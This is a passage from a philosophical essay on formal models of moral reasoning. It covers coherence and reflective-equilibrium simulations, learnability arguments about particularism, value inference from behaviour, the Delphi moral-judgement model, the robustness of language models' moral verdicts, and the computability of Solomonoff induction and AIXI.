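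The other answer, which Thagard defends in *Coherence, Truth, and the Development of Scientific Knowledge* (2007), is that the right kind of coherence leads at least approximately to truth. He argues that a theory is getting closer to the truth if it explains more and more phenomena and if scientists uncover the mechanisms beneath its explanations. This doesn't carry over easily to ethics, since nobody has proposed a deeper mechanism that makes the surgeon's act wrong. Thagard and Verbeurgt concede that the problem is more serious for ethics, and hope that moral judgements can gain some objectivity from the factual beliefs connected to them. That can't help here, because the facts in the table are not in dispute. Marcello Guarini has also argued against Thagard that coherence is less useful for understanding moral reasoning than its defenders believe.

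Van Rooij and Wright mainly challenge the psychological claim that people reason by maximizing coherence. If the problem is NP-hard, either people don't maximize coherence, or the networks in their heads have some special property that makes it feasible, and a theorist has to say what the property is. A theorist can't defend the claim by saying that people use a heuristic, because wherever the heuristic's answer differs from the most coherent split, people who use it aren't maximizing coherence.

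Finding the most coherent set of beliefs is tractable when the network has few negative constraints, though whether human beliefs have this property is an open question. If a network has only ten negative constraints, at most 20 beliefs take part in them, and a program can try all the million or so ways of dividing those 20 into accepted and rejected. For each division, only positive constraints affect the remaining beliefs, and a standard fast method places them optimally. A moral philosopher, unlike a psychologist, can also treat maximum coherence as the criterion of justified belief and the heuristic as a decision procedure. This removes the contradiction but does not answer Millgram's objection.

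Another limitation of the model, which Thagard and Verbeurgt acknowledge, is that its constraints join only two beliefs at a time. Three beliefs can be inconsistent together even though any two of them are compatible, as with these claims: in some trolley cases it is wrong to sacrifice the one person, in no trolley case can one save everybody, and one must always save the greater number.

### Adjusting commitments and theory in turn

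*Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun 2021) presents a model that can represent such a conflict, because it includes arguments with several premises. The model separates a person's *commitments* (the sentences they accept) from their *theory* (a set of principles meant to systematize the commitments). Both come from a fixed pool of n sentences and their negations, although in life people may keep encountering new considerations indefinitely. The theory must be consistent with all the arguments, but the commitments only have to avoid including both a sentence and its negation, so they may still be inconsistent given the arguments.

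A pair of commitments C and theory T, for someone who started with commitments C₀, scores

Z = α_A · account + α_S · systematicity + α_F · faithfulness,

where the three weights add up to 1. The parts are as follows.

- **Account** is 1 − (d/n)². The theory adds 1 to d for each commitment it contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each implication the person hasn't accepted.
- **Systematicity** is 1 − ((p − 1)/q)², for a theory with p principles that together imply q sentences, counting the principles themselves.
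- **Faithfulness** is 1 − (e/n)², where e is the number of initial commitments the person has dropped or reversed. Adding new commitments costs nothing.

The three can conflict. A long list of principles can account for almost anything but is unsystematic, and a systematic theory may require giving up initial judgements.

The process alternates between two steps. The person keeps the commitments fixed and picks the theory with the highest Z, then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments with the highest Z. *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) illustrates these steps with a small example. Someone starts with three judgements: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander must not push a man in front of a trolley to save five workmen, and a bystander may divert the trolley towards one workman. The fourth sentence in the pool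 is the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone. It implies the first two judgements and contradicts the third. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

With the commitments fixed, the principle scores 0.942. A theory that lists the three judgements scores 0.909, because it needs three principles. So the person adopts the principle. With the theory fixed, the best change is to accept the principle as a commitment and reverse the judgement about diverting the trolley, which raises Z to 0.994. No further change raises Z, so the process stops.

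The process always ends. At each step the person picks the best available option, so Z never falls. If the current theory or commitments are tied for best, the person keeps them, so every change raises Z. The person therefore never returns to an earlier state, and since the pool is finite, the changes must eventually stop. Beisbart and colleagues call the final state a *fixed point*.

A fixed point need not be a *global optimum*, a state with the highest possible Z. Changing only the theory or only the commitments may lower Z even when changing both would raise it. A global optimum also need not be an equilibrium in the ordinary sense. With weights of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 in the trolley case, the best state accepts the principle and keeps the judgement that contradicts it, because abandoning an initial commitment would now lower Z more than removing the contradiction would raise it. Beisbart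 and colleagues therefore reserve the term *full* reflective equilibrium for a global optimum whose theory implies every commitment and nothing else.

### How often the process succeeds

Beisbart and colleagues first ran simulations with 500 random starting points and a pool of seven sentences. They found that 95% of fixed points were global optima, and three-quarters of these were full equilibria. When they varied the weights instead, the figures were 88% and 65%. All these tests used the same simple set of inferences.

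In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) ran a much larger test. They generated 200 random sets of arguments for pools of six to nine sentences, and combined each with 20 random sets of initial commitments and 36 choices of weights. They ran every combination on four variants of the model, for 576,000 set-ups in all. Two variants keep the squares in the formulas and two replace them with linear penalties. Within each pair, one variant searches every possible theory or every possible set of commitments at each step, while the other searches locally, changing the attitude to at most one sentence per step.

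The program breaks ties at random, so a single set-up can lead to several outcomes. Freivogel and Cacean followed all the resulting branches, over four million in total, and each branch counts as one run in the percentages below.

| Variant | Runs that end at a global optimum | Global optima that some run reaches | Runs that end in full equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, wide search | 75% | 49% | 9% |
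| Linear, wide search | 73% | 33% | 23% |
| Squared, local search | 35% | 27% | 8% |
| Linear, local search | 54% | 14% | 48% |

The 48% for linear local search is less impressive than it looks, because many of those runs end in the same states. Freivogel and Cacean found that only 20% of the distinct fixed points this variant reached were full equilibria.

The averages also hide how strongly the results depend on the weights. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, the proportion of distinct fixed points that are optimal for the original model, with squares and wide search, ranges from 31% when account has a weight of 0.8 to 98% when systematicity has a weight of 0.7 and the other two share the rest. The first simulations used weights that favoured systematicity, which may explain part of their success.

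Squaring makes full equilibrium rare because it penalizes small misfits very little. A state that departs slightly from both the initial commitments and the theory scores better than a state with a perfect fit to one and a poor fit to the other. Linear penalties count each misfit equally, so the best state fully satisfies whichever of account and faithfulness has more weight. Freivogel and Cacean prove that if account has more weight, every global optimum of the linear model is a full equilibrium. If faithfulness has more weight, the best state keeps every initial commitment. Across all weightings, about a quarter of the global optima had commitments that were inconsistent given the arguments, so maximizing this score does not guarantee consistency.

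Local search matters most for real problems, because wide search soon becomes impossible. A person can accept, reject or be silent about each of n sentences, which gives 3ⁿ possible sets of commitments. One reconstruction of Judith Jarvis Thomson's article on the trolley problem needs 25 sentences, so wide search would have to consider about 850 billion sets at a single step. Local search considers a few dozen at most. But Freivogel and Cacean found that its success rate fell as the pool of sentences grew, even between six and nine. It can also miss improvements that depend on an argument with two premises, because changing one sentence doesn't help until the other changes too. Allowing more changes per step brings back the exponential growth. Linear local search did better than every other variant when systematicity had more weight than account, so it isn't hopeless. Freivogel and Cacean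 warn against extrapolating from such small pools to realistic ones, where nobody can compute the optimum for comparison.

### Whether different starting points lead to the same place

Critics of reflective equilibrium, Peter Singer among the earliest, have suspected that people with different convictions will reach different equilibria. Freivogel tested this with the original model, using 13,000 random sets of arguments and two random starting points for each. About half of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium. Of those, 77% led to exactly one and the rest led to more than one, depending on how ties were broken, so even a single person with fixed weights may have more than one possible equilibrium. Among the 2,444 pairs in which both starting points led to a single full equilibrium, only 27% reached the same one.

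Agreement did increase, however. Only 7% of the paired starting points were compatible, meaning that someone could hold both sets of commitments without contradiction, whereas 31% of the paired equilibria were. The search for systematicity probably explains this, since few theories imply a lot from a few principles, and people who look for one are likely to converge. But the search can also create disagreement, as it did in 17% of the cases where the starting points were compatible, because the only theories that fitted both sets of judgements were too unwieldy for either person to adopt.

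Some critics go further and say that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. Freivogel tested this by trying all 2,186 possible starting points for each of 30 sets of arguments. Typically, 870 starting points led to full equilibria, but there were only 22 different equilibria among them. The method therefore eliminates most combinations of beliefs, though not any single belief. For every sentence in every set of arguments, some equilibrium included the sentence and another included its negation.

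Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is a pluralist account of justification, on which people can be justified in holding different views. That reading is reasonable, but it means the method doesn't define one verdict function for everybody. Its inputs have to include the starting commitments and the weights, and its output may be a set of answers. Real people may converge more than Freivogel's simulated agents, which started at random and never interacted, because people share much of their upbringing and can argue with each other. But Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* guaranteed that each member of a community would reach an equilibrium and placed many constraints on how the members deliberated, yet the community as a whole rarely settled on a small number of equilibria.

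## Learning moral judgements and values from data

Nearly everyone learns to make moral judgements, mostly from remarks about particular cases, but few people can state the principles behind their judgements. Children hear that some acts are unfair or cruel, then apply those words to new acts. If a machine can learn in the same way, people could use a moral theory that no one can write down. Whether a machine can do so depends largely on how regular the correct moral judgements are.

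### Whether moral words need a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith turned facts about learning into an argument against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). They begin with someone who breaks a promise. We judge the act wrong, then find out that it was necessary to save a life and judge it right. Later we hear that many more people died because of the broken promise, and we go back to our first judgement. Each time, a descriptive fact (one that we can state without moral words) changes the verdict. The argument goes roughly as follows:

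1. Two acts can't differ in rightness unless they also differ in some descriptive way.
2. So "right" picks out a set of acts that differ descriptively from all the others. Either these acts share some descriptive pattern or the set is *shapeless*.
3. People learn the word from finitely many examples and then apply it to new cases.
4. If the set were shapeless, the examples would tell them nothing about new cases.
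5. So there is a pattern.

Particularists reject the conclusion, or deny that it matters. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) describes their position as the claim that no finite statement captures when a feature of a situation counts as a reason. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, their main motivation is that principles often have exceptions, which often have their own exceptions.

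Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, accepts that people gain a general competence from particular cases. *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* (Smith 2006) explains that Dancy allows that a principle may emerge from experience and remind us what sort of importance a property can have. The next case may still be different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a cautious version of the view, on which some moral principles may exist but rational moral thought doesn't depend on them. This version is compatible with a pattern, as long as good judges don't need to know it.

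Tsu's *Shapelessness and predication* defends the bolder claim that the moral really is shapeless. Comparing "right" with "funny" can make this plausible. Funny things have little in common except that they amuse people, but children learn the word because they already share other people's sense of humour. This seems to me too quick a defence of particularism, because a sense of humour is a finite mechanism in the brain. A full description of that mechanism, however long and useless, would also describe the pattern in what people find funny.

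Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, who also oppose particularism, argue from moral knowledge instead. A person who knows that an act is wrong can have taken in only a limited number of relevant features, and listing those features gives a principle without exceptions. But each such principle may cover very few cases, so a full set could be as unwieldy as a table of verdicts.

The argument from learning does not fully support its conclusion. Competent speakers agree about most ordinary cases, so those cases must follow a pattern. But the correct verdicts in rare dilemmas, where people disagree anyway, could still follow no pattern.

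### How many examples a learner needs

Learning theory makes the fourth step of the argument precise. In the framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner starts with a set H of candidate rules, one of which is correct. The learner sees m random cases with their correct verdicts and chooses any rule that fits all of them. Let e be the error we permit on new cases and d the permitted chance that the learner fails to meet that standard. Then a sufficient number of examples is

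m = (1/e)(ln|H| + ln(1/d)),

where |H| is the number of candidate rules and ln is the natural logarithm.

To prove the formula, suppose a rule errs on more than a fraction e of cases. The chance that it fits m random examples is less than (1 − e)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−em). There are at most |H| such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m examples is less than |H| · exp(−em). Setting this bound equal to d and solving for m gives the formula.

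Suppose that cases differ in 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the act breaks a promise, and that e and d are both 0.05. The answer depends enormously on what kinds of rule the learner considers:

| Candidate rules | Number of rules | Sufficient examples |
|---|---|---|
| Simple conjunctions | 3^20 | about 500 |
| Exceptions to exceptions, up to ten layers | at most 2 × 80^10 | about 950 |
| Three conjunctions joined by "or" | at most 3^60 | about 1,400 |
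| Any rule whatsoever | 2^(2^20) | about 14.5 million |

A simple conjunction permits an act only if certain features are present and others are absent. Each of the 20 features may be required, forbidden or ignored, so there are 3^20 such rules. If the rules are unrestricted, the formula gives a sample size of 14.5 million examples, although there are only 2^20 = 1,048,576 different cases.

The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but sometimes fewer will do. If the verdicts follow no pattern, however, the learner will get half of the unseen cases wrong, so it has to see 90% of all cases to bring the error down to 5%. If every case is equally common, this takes about 2.4 million random examples, because many are repeats.

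The second row shows that exceptions to exceptions, which motivate particularism, don't by themselves make a rule hard to learn. A learner can represent the promise example as a list: if many more people die, the act is wrong; otherwise, if it saves a life, it is right; otherwise, if it breaks a promise, it is wrong. Each layer has 40 possible tests (20 features, each present or absent) and two possible verdicts, which gives the 80. Fewer than a thousand examples are enough to learn ten layers of this kind.

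Having enough examples doesn't guarantee that a learner can find the rule in a reasonable time. Simple conjunctions are easy to find, because the learner can start with every possible requirement, including contradictory ones, and delete any that some permitted case fails to meet. But Valiant and Leonard Pitt proved in the 1980s that it is NP-hard to find three conjunctions joined by "or" that fit the data, even though the number of examples needed is modest.

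A learner can get around this by using more data to save computation. Every such rule is equivalent to a long list of conditions, each of which requires at least one of up to three things to be true. The deletion method finds a suitable list quickly, but there are far more of these lists than original rules, so the formula now gives about 138,000 examples.

All these figures are based on the assumption that the example verdicts are correct. This is the hardest assumption to satisfy for moral learning, because people make mistakes and there is no agreement on which judgements are mistaken.

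### Telling values from mistakes

The problem is easiest to see when the data are people's choices. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a method for inferring what people want from the choices they make. It represents their wants as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation. Since people often fail to get what they want, the method also needs an account of how they fail.

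Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function together with a *planner*. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and all the person's biases are part of it. Suppose Ann takes cake instead of fruit every evening. Two explanations fit:

- Ann prefers cake, and her planner picks what she prefers.
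- Ann prefers fruit, and her planner picks the opposite of what she prefers.

Watching a person for longer won't reveal which reward function she has. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation, and the problem remains. For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner, meaning a procedure that turns reward functions into behaviour, that produces that behaviour from that reward function. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces the same behaviour.

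Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that we can't choose between rival explanations of behaviour by preferring the simplest, as scientists usually do, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation (the measure behind the *universal prior*, which favours short programs). Starting from the true explanation of Ann's behaviour, we can reverse both her reward function and her planner by adding two minus signs. The behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer, so simplicity can't separate her values from their opposite.

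Some silly explanations are simpler still, such as that Ann wants nothing and just behaves as she does, or that she wants whatever she does at each moment. A program for either needs only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation has to reproduce her behaviour.

A sensible explanation also has to describe Ann's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. If this is a bias, the explanation must specify how strong it is and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that such details make sensible explanations more complex than silly ones, but present this as a conjecture. Their result about reversed values doesn't depend on that conjecture. Both claims require a reasonable programming language, because someone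 could design a language in which any chosen explanation has the shortest program.

Whatever an AI system does based on its guess, some reward function that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss. But people often agree about what others want and when they make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about what counts as reasonable, which they could not have learned from observation alone. The result covers only behaviour, so it leaves open whether a complete model of Ann's brain would help.

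Later researchers have looked for assumptions that narrow the possibilities enough to be useful. The most common is that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they make mistakes at random but choose better options more often. This rules out Ann's perverse planner but doesn't determine her reward function. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, choice probabilities reveal only the differences between the long-run values of the available actions. For example, someone walking home may care only about arriving, or may also enjoy each step towards home and equally dislike each step away from it. These extra likes and dislikes add up to the same amount on every route home, so the person takes the same route either way.

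Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an observer can resolve this kind of ambiguity by watching a rational person in enough different environments. But no set of environments resolves the ambiguity between values and mistakes. Researchers can also fix one of the unknowns in advance. For example, an observer who assumes that a tennis player on serve wants only to win the game can infer the player's beliefs. The observer can instead assume that the player's beliefs match the real probabilities, and infer the reward.

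*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) takes a more empirical approach. It uses cases where people's goals are known to model how they turn goals into behaviour, then uses that model to infer the goals behind other behaviour. For example, researchers could give volunteers a goal and record how they fall short of it. The method relies on people making similar mistakes when they pursue their own goals. This is plausible for clumsiness and forgetfulness, but less so for self-deception, which may not occur when someone else has chosen the goal.

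In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that people already know how to get what they want. They consider someone who is still learning, such as a new driver. In one version, the learner's average loss compared with the best strategy shrinks to zero. In another, the learner gradually becomes noisily rational. For each version, they prove that certain methods can recover preferences to a guaranteed standard, or that no such guarantee is possible.

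Moral judgements have the same ambiguity as choices. Many people judge that a bystander may divert a trolley towards one person but may not push someone in front of it. They may hold a principle against using people as a means, or they may care only about the number of deaths and be squeamish about pushing. Philosophers have defended both explanations. A system could predict these judgements perfectly without showing which explanation is correct. Someone who wants to correct mistakes in the judgements would make different corrections depending on the explanation.

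### The claim that learning human behaviour is intractable

A more radical objection is that no machine could even learn to predict the judgements. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offer a proof that learning human-like cognition from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has error-free records of situations and human responses and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The method has to find a program, below some maximum length, whose responses are human-like slightly more often than random responses, and it doesn't have to succeed every time.

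The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. Someone receives samples from a source, each consisting of a string of bits and a yes-or-no label. They also know that one of two things is true: either some short, efficient program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They have to say which. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, anyone could solve this problem quickly:

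1. Run the method on samples from the source, several times.
2. Test each resulting program on fresh samples and keep the best one.
3. Answer "perfect" if the best program clearly beats chance, and "chance" if it doesn't.

Since no fast method solves Perfect-vs-Chance, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's method can't exist. They argue that any AI system engineers build in the near future will be a "decoy" that differs from people in a vast number of situations.

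*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof by van Rooij and colleagues. They introduce the problem with samples of human behaviour, but their proof allows samples from any source that a fast program can imitate. The theorem therefore rules out a method that learns from every such source, but human behaviour is one particular source with a great deal of structure. The same reasoning would prove that no machine can learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection on which machines do well, or even to tell bright images from dark ones.

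Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof but, as Guerzhoy acknowledges, doesn't establish that human behaviour is learnable. A repaired proof would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and show that the hard cases occur in it naturally. For example, people can encrypt messages with pen and paper, and a learner without the key couldn't predict the results, but few would count that as a failure to learn how humans think.

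Encryption reveals a weakness in the argument of Jackson, Pettit and Smith. A short program can produce the pattern in an encrypted message, but an outsider can't learn to continue it from examples. Moral verdicts could likewise follow a pattern that nobody can learn. This is very unlikely for ordinary moral words, because children learn them. The biases children bring to the task, whatever they are, evidently suit it, and a machine might acquire similar ones from the vast amount of text in which people praise and blame each other.

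### Agreeing on many values

A machine can also ask people what they value instead of inferring it. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, studies how much communication this takes. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M tasks. Each task has a function that scores its possible states from 0 to 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores for each task differ by at most e. Nayebi proves that for some functions and beliefs they must exchange on the order of

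M · N² · log(1/e)

bits, however intelligent they are.

The number of tasks matters most for moral learning. For one person and one machine, with a thousand separate values and a precision of 1%, M · log(1/e) is only about 6,600 bits, less than a page of text. If every combination of 30 yes-or-no features needed its own independent score, there would be about a billion scores. The number of bits becomes prohibitive only when there are enormously many values and none follows from the others, which is close to what shapelessness would mean in practice.

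The N² in the bound looks too high. In the example used in Nayebi's proof, each agent has a private number and all must agree on the sum. Nayebi adds up the bits that each pair of agents needs, but one message can help many pairs. The agents could pass a running total from one to the next and then send the result back, which takes about 2N messages.

Nayebi also gives a method that always reaches agreement. The number of messages it needs grows in proportion to the number of possible states in a task, which may grow exponentially with the number of features. With limited computing power and noisy messages, the guarantees become exponentially worse. These are upper limits on what this method needs, so a better method might need much less.

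### Delphi

The most ambitious attempt to learn everyday moral judgement directly is Delphi, a language model that Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. They took the idea from Rawls, who proposed in 1951 collecting many people's judgements about many cases and looking for the patterns. They trained Delphi on 1.7 million judgements, mostly from educated white Americans paid to do the work online. Delphi reads a short description, such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and replies with a short verdict, in this case "it's bad".

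On new examples from the same collection, Delphi's answers matched the crowdworkers' judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4 without special training. Delphi also handled changes of context well. It labelled killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 situations to test this ability, and whenever they added context to a simple situation, Delphi's answer shifted in the same direction as people's judgements.

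Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy with only 0.1% of the training data, fewer than 2,000 judgements. It needed so few because it had already been trained on a large amount of text and on common-sense questions, so it didn't have to choose among all conceivable rules. The full data set, a thousand times larger, raised accuracy only to 93.2%, cutting the error roughly in half. Under the simple formula, a thousand times as many examples would allow a thousandth of the error. The remaining mistakes may partly reflect disagreement among the crowdworkers, which more of their data can't remove.

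Delphi fails in several ways. Jiang and colleagues tested whether it would agree that each of 213 groups of people has each of 38 human rights. Its answers were wrong in 1.3% of cases, most often about poor or homeless people and people from places such as North Korea. When the statements said that people *should have* the right, the error rate fell to 0.2%, so some of the wrong answers may have been descriptions of how the world is. Delphi also labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India, where many people find it offensive, and it gave poor answers to bizarre questions, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

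Users of the first public version of Delphi, in 2021, found stranger inconsistencies. The Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi's answer to spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children was "reasonable". Its answers were more favourable for $15,000 and $15 million, but for $15 billion the answer was that the spending was wasteful.

To reduce such errors, Jiang and colleagues built a hybrid that resembles Thagard and Verbeurgt's model of coherence. The hybrid splits a situation into parts, collects Delphi's verdicts on them, and adds verdicts from ten general moral rules, such as "do not kill". Then it looks for the set of verdicts that violates the fewest logical constraints. It was 3.7 percentage points more accurate than Delphi on deliberately provocative questions, for which there are few training examples, and 2 points less accurate on ordinary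 ones.

### What a test score can establish

If a system makes no mistakes on 1,000 random test cases, we can be 95% confident that it errs on less than 0.3% of cases from the same source. This is a strong result about typical cases, but the test may not include any rare, serious cases.

Rare cases are also the ones on which moral theories disagree. Utilitarians and Kantians both approve of helping a friend and disapprove of spreading fake news. If their theories disagree about one case in 1,000, a learner needs about 3,000 random examples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case, and the person who judged that case may have made a mistake. So a system can score very highly without having learned one theory rather than the other, and this may become apparent only when someone asks it about an unusual decision.

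Researchers can improve on random test cases by choosing cases on which the candidate theories disagree, or by changing details that shouldn't matter. Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, changed such details in 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Small changes of wording reversed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, which is within the 4–13% that changed when the models were asked the same question again. Telling the same story from a different point of view reversed 24.3%, mostly in ambiguous cases.

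Some of those reversals may not be errors, because a first-person story may suggest things about the narrator that a neutral report does not. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) provides cleaner evidence. Its 60 distractors are emotional pictures and stories with no bearing on the moral question, and adding them shifted models' judgements by 30% or more in some cases, even when the right answer was clear. Psychologists have found that smells and background noise influence human judgements too, and models may have learned this mistake from people along with human values.

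Models also lose information about how much people disagree. The Moral Machine experiment asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that larger models share the majority's preferences but apply them almost without exception, whereas people's answers are more mixed. If 60% of people would spare one group, a model that always spares that group would get a perfect score on a test that measures only agreement with the majority. The survey also reports that models' judgements match people's well in some languages and poorly in others.

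Training models to be more consistent doesn't necessarily make their judgements better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) examines models trained on moral arguments that they had rewarded themselves, and describes the result as "decisive but pliable". One of its tests checks whether a model keeps its verdict when the order of the options is reversed, which a model could pass by always siding with the narrator. Others check whether the model sides with the narrator and whether it can identify the moral of a fable with a rewritten plot. The fable test can detect wrong answers because each of its 709 fables has an accepted moral, but there is no accepted answer for the cases that divide moral theories.

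## Maximizing expected value with a universal prior

A machine that had learned people's values perfectly would still have to predict the consequences of its acts. According to many moral theories, an agent that is unsure of those consequences should maximize expected value, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability. Applying such a theory therefore requires a probability for each outcome.

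Evidence alone doesn't supply the probabilities needed to calculate expected value. Suppose a health ministry is deciding whether to approve a drug that has helped each of its first twenty patients. The drug may help everyone, or it may help those twenty patients and harm all the rest. Both hypotheses fit the record, so what the ministry should expect for the next patient depends on how probable each hypothesis was before the trial. An assignment of probabilities before any evidence is called a *prior*. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff published the best-developed proposal for a prior that covers every hypothesis.

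### Weighing hypotheses by the length of their programs

Write the drug's record as a string of bits, with 0 for a patient it helped and 1 for a patient it harmed. Then choose a programming language in which one can write any program, and toss a fair coin to produce a random program bit by bit. The *Solomonoff prior* of a string x is the probability that the random program's output begins with x:

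M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|).

The sum runs over the programs p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits, counted up to the last bit the computer needs to read. A string's *Kolmogorov complexity* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so strings with low complexity get a high prior. To predict the next patient's result, one compares M(x followed by 0) with M(x followed by 1).

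Suppose a 50-bit program outputs zeros forever, and a 60-bit program outputs twenty zeros and then ones. The second program is longer because it also has to specify the number twenty. The first has 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight of the second. If these were the only programs that fitted the record, the chance of harm to the next patient would be 1 in 1,025. If harming a patient is 2,000 times as bad as helping one is good, the expected value of treating the next patient is negative, and the ministry should reject the drug.

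The prior's main attraction is that an agent using it learns any pattern a program can produce. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng et al., 2009) adapts a proof that limits the agent's total prediction error. If a program of K bits generates the data, the expected sum of squared errors over an infinite sequence of predictions is at most K × ln 2, or about 693 for a 1,000-bit program. That is impressive for an endless future, but it allows hundreds of badly wrong predictions, and a moral agent's most serious decisions may depend on them.

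### AIXI

Marcus Hutter's *AIXI*, which he introduced in 2000, is an agent that combines this prior with planning. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. With two steps to go, AIXI gives its next act, a, the score

V(a) = Σᵢ maxₖ Σⱼ (rᵢ + rⱼ) · w(a, i, k, j).

Here i is the response to a, k is the second act, j is the response to k, and rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards. The weight w is the sum of 2^(−|q|) over every program q that fits everything the agent has seen so far and would respond to a and k with i and j. AIXI chooses the act with the highest score. A longer horizon adds more layers of the same kind. AIXI has become the standard model of an agent with unlimited computing power. MetaEthical.AI, a proposal for aligning AI, is described by its author as "AIXI for Friendliness".

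A moral theory has to evaluate more than a reward signal. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) replace the rewards with a utility function that scores whole histories of acts and observations. This comes closer to ethics, although a utilitarian also cares about people the agent will never observe. The function has to be continuous, meaning that events far enough in the future make only a tiny difference to the score. Otherwise there may be no best plan. In one of their examples, an agent earns 1 − 1/t if it first acts at step t, with no penalty for delay. Waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever earns nothing.

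### Why no algorithm computes them

A computer can approximate M(x) the same way it approximates the harm of the promise-breaking machines, by running all programs in parallel and adding each program's weight to a total once its output begins with x. Here too, it can't compute how much weight it has yet to add.

No algorithm can compute the prior to any desired precision. Suppose one could. Then a short program could use it to estimate, at each step, the probabilities of 0 and 1 given the string so far, and write the bit with the lower estimate. If the estimates are reasonably accurate, that bit's true probability is at most 0.6, so after t bits the prior of the string is at most 0.6ᵗ. But the program has some fixed length k, so the prior of the string is always at least 2^(−k). This is a contradiction, because 0.6ᵗ is smaller than 2^(−k) for large t. The proof is a light adaptation of one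 in Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015).

A similar argument shows that no algorithm can compute AIXI's actions. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) describes a world that gives no reward as long as the agent acts as AIXI would, and gives the maximum reward forever once the agent acts differently. If an algorithm computed AIXI's actions, a program could run this world, and AIXI would give that program some positive weight w. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own behaviour, so after enough unrewarded steps, its expected reward for continuing would fall below w. But its expected reward for acting differently would be at least w. AIXI would therefore act differently from AIXI, which is a contradiction.

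### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable functions are much harder to approximate than others. The prior is *approximable from below*, because its estimates only rise. The probability of the next bit is a ratio of two such estimates, so its estimates can rise or fall, and it is only limit computable. If a function is not even limit computable, no algorithm makes guesses that always settle on the correct answer. The next level of the hierarchy contains functions that would be limit computable for a machine that could look up the answer to any halting problem.

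Leike and Hutter's two papers place the prior and several agents in this hierarchy:

| What an agent might want | Where it falls |
|---|---|
| Solomonoff prior of a string | Approximable from below |
| Probability of the next bit | Limit computable |
| AIXI's best act | Uncomputable, at most one level above limit computable |
| An act within a small fixed loss of AIXI's best | Limit computable |
| The best act, if the true probabilities are computable | Limit computable |
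| An act within a small fixed loss, if the true probabilities are computable | Computable |

The results for AIXI depend on a correction to its definition. Some programs stop producing output, which can be read as the world ending. For an unlimited future, Hutter's original definition counted rewards only in histories that never end. Suppose one act earns a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another earns almost nothing in a world that continues without further rewards. The original AIXI chooses the second. As a moral theory, this would make a rescue worthless if the world ended the next day. Leike and Hutter count every reward up to the world's end, which also brings AIXI one level closer to computable. Under the original definition, even near-optimal acts are not limit computable for some programming languages.

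Wyeth and Hutter question whether the end of a program's output should be interpreted as the end of the world. They suggest treating it as ignorance about what comes next, and assuming the worst. With suitable utility functions, an algorithm can then approximate a plan's expected value from below, so the true value is at least as high as each estimate. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that this does not justify assuming the worst. Similarly, a cautious moral theory may be easier to approximate, but that is no reason to think it correct.

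### Exact ties

The table shows that requiring exactly the best act moves the problem up one level of the hierarchy, whether or not the true probabilities are computable. This happens because acts can tie in expected value.

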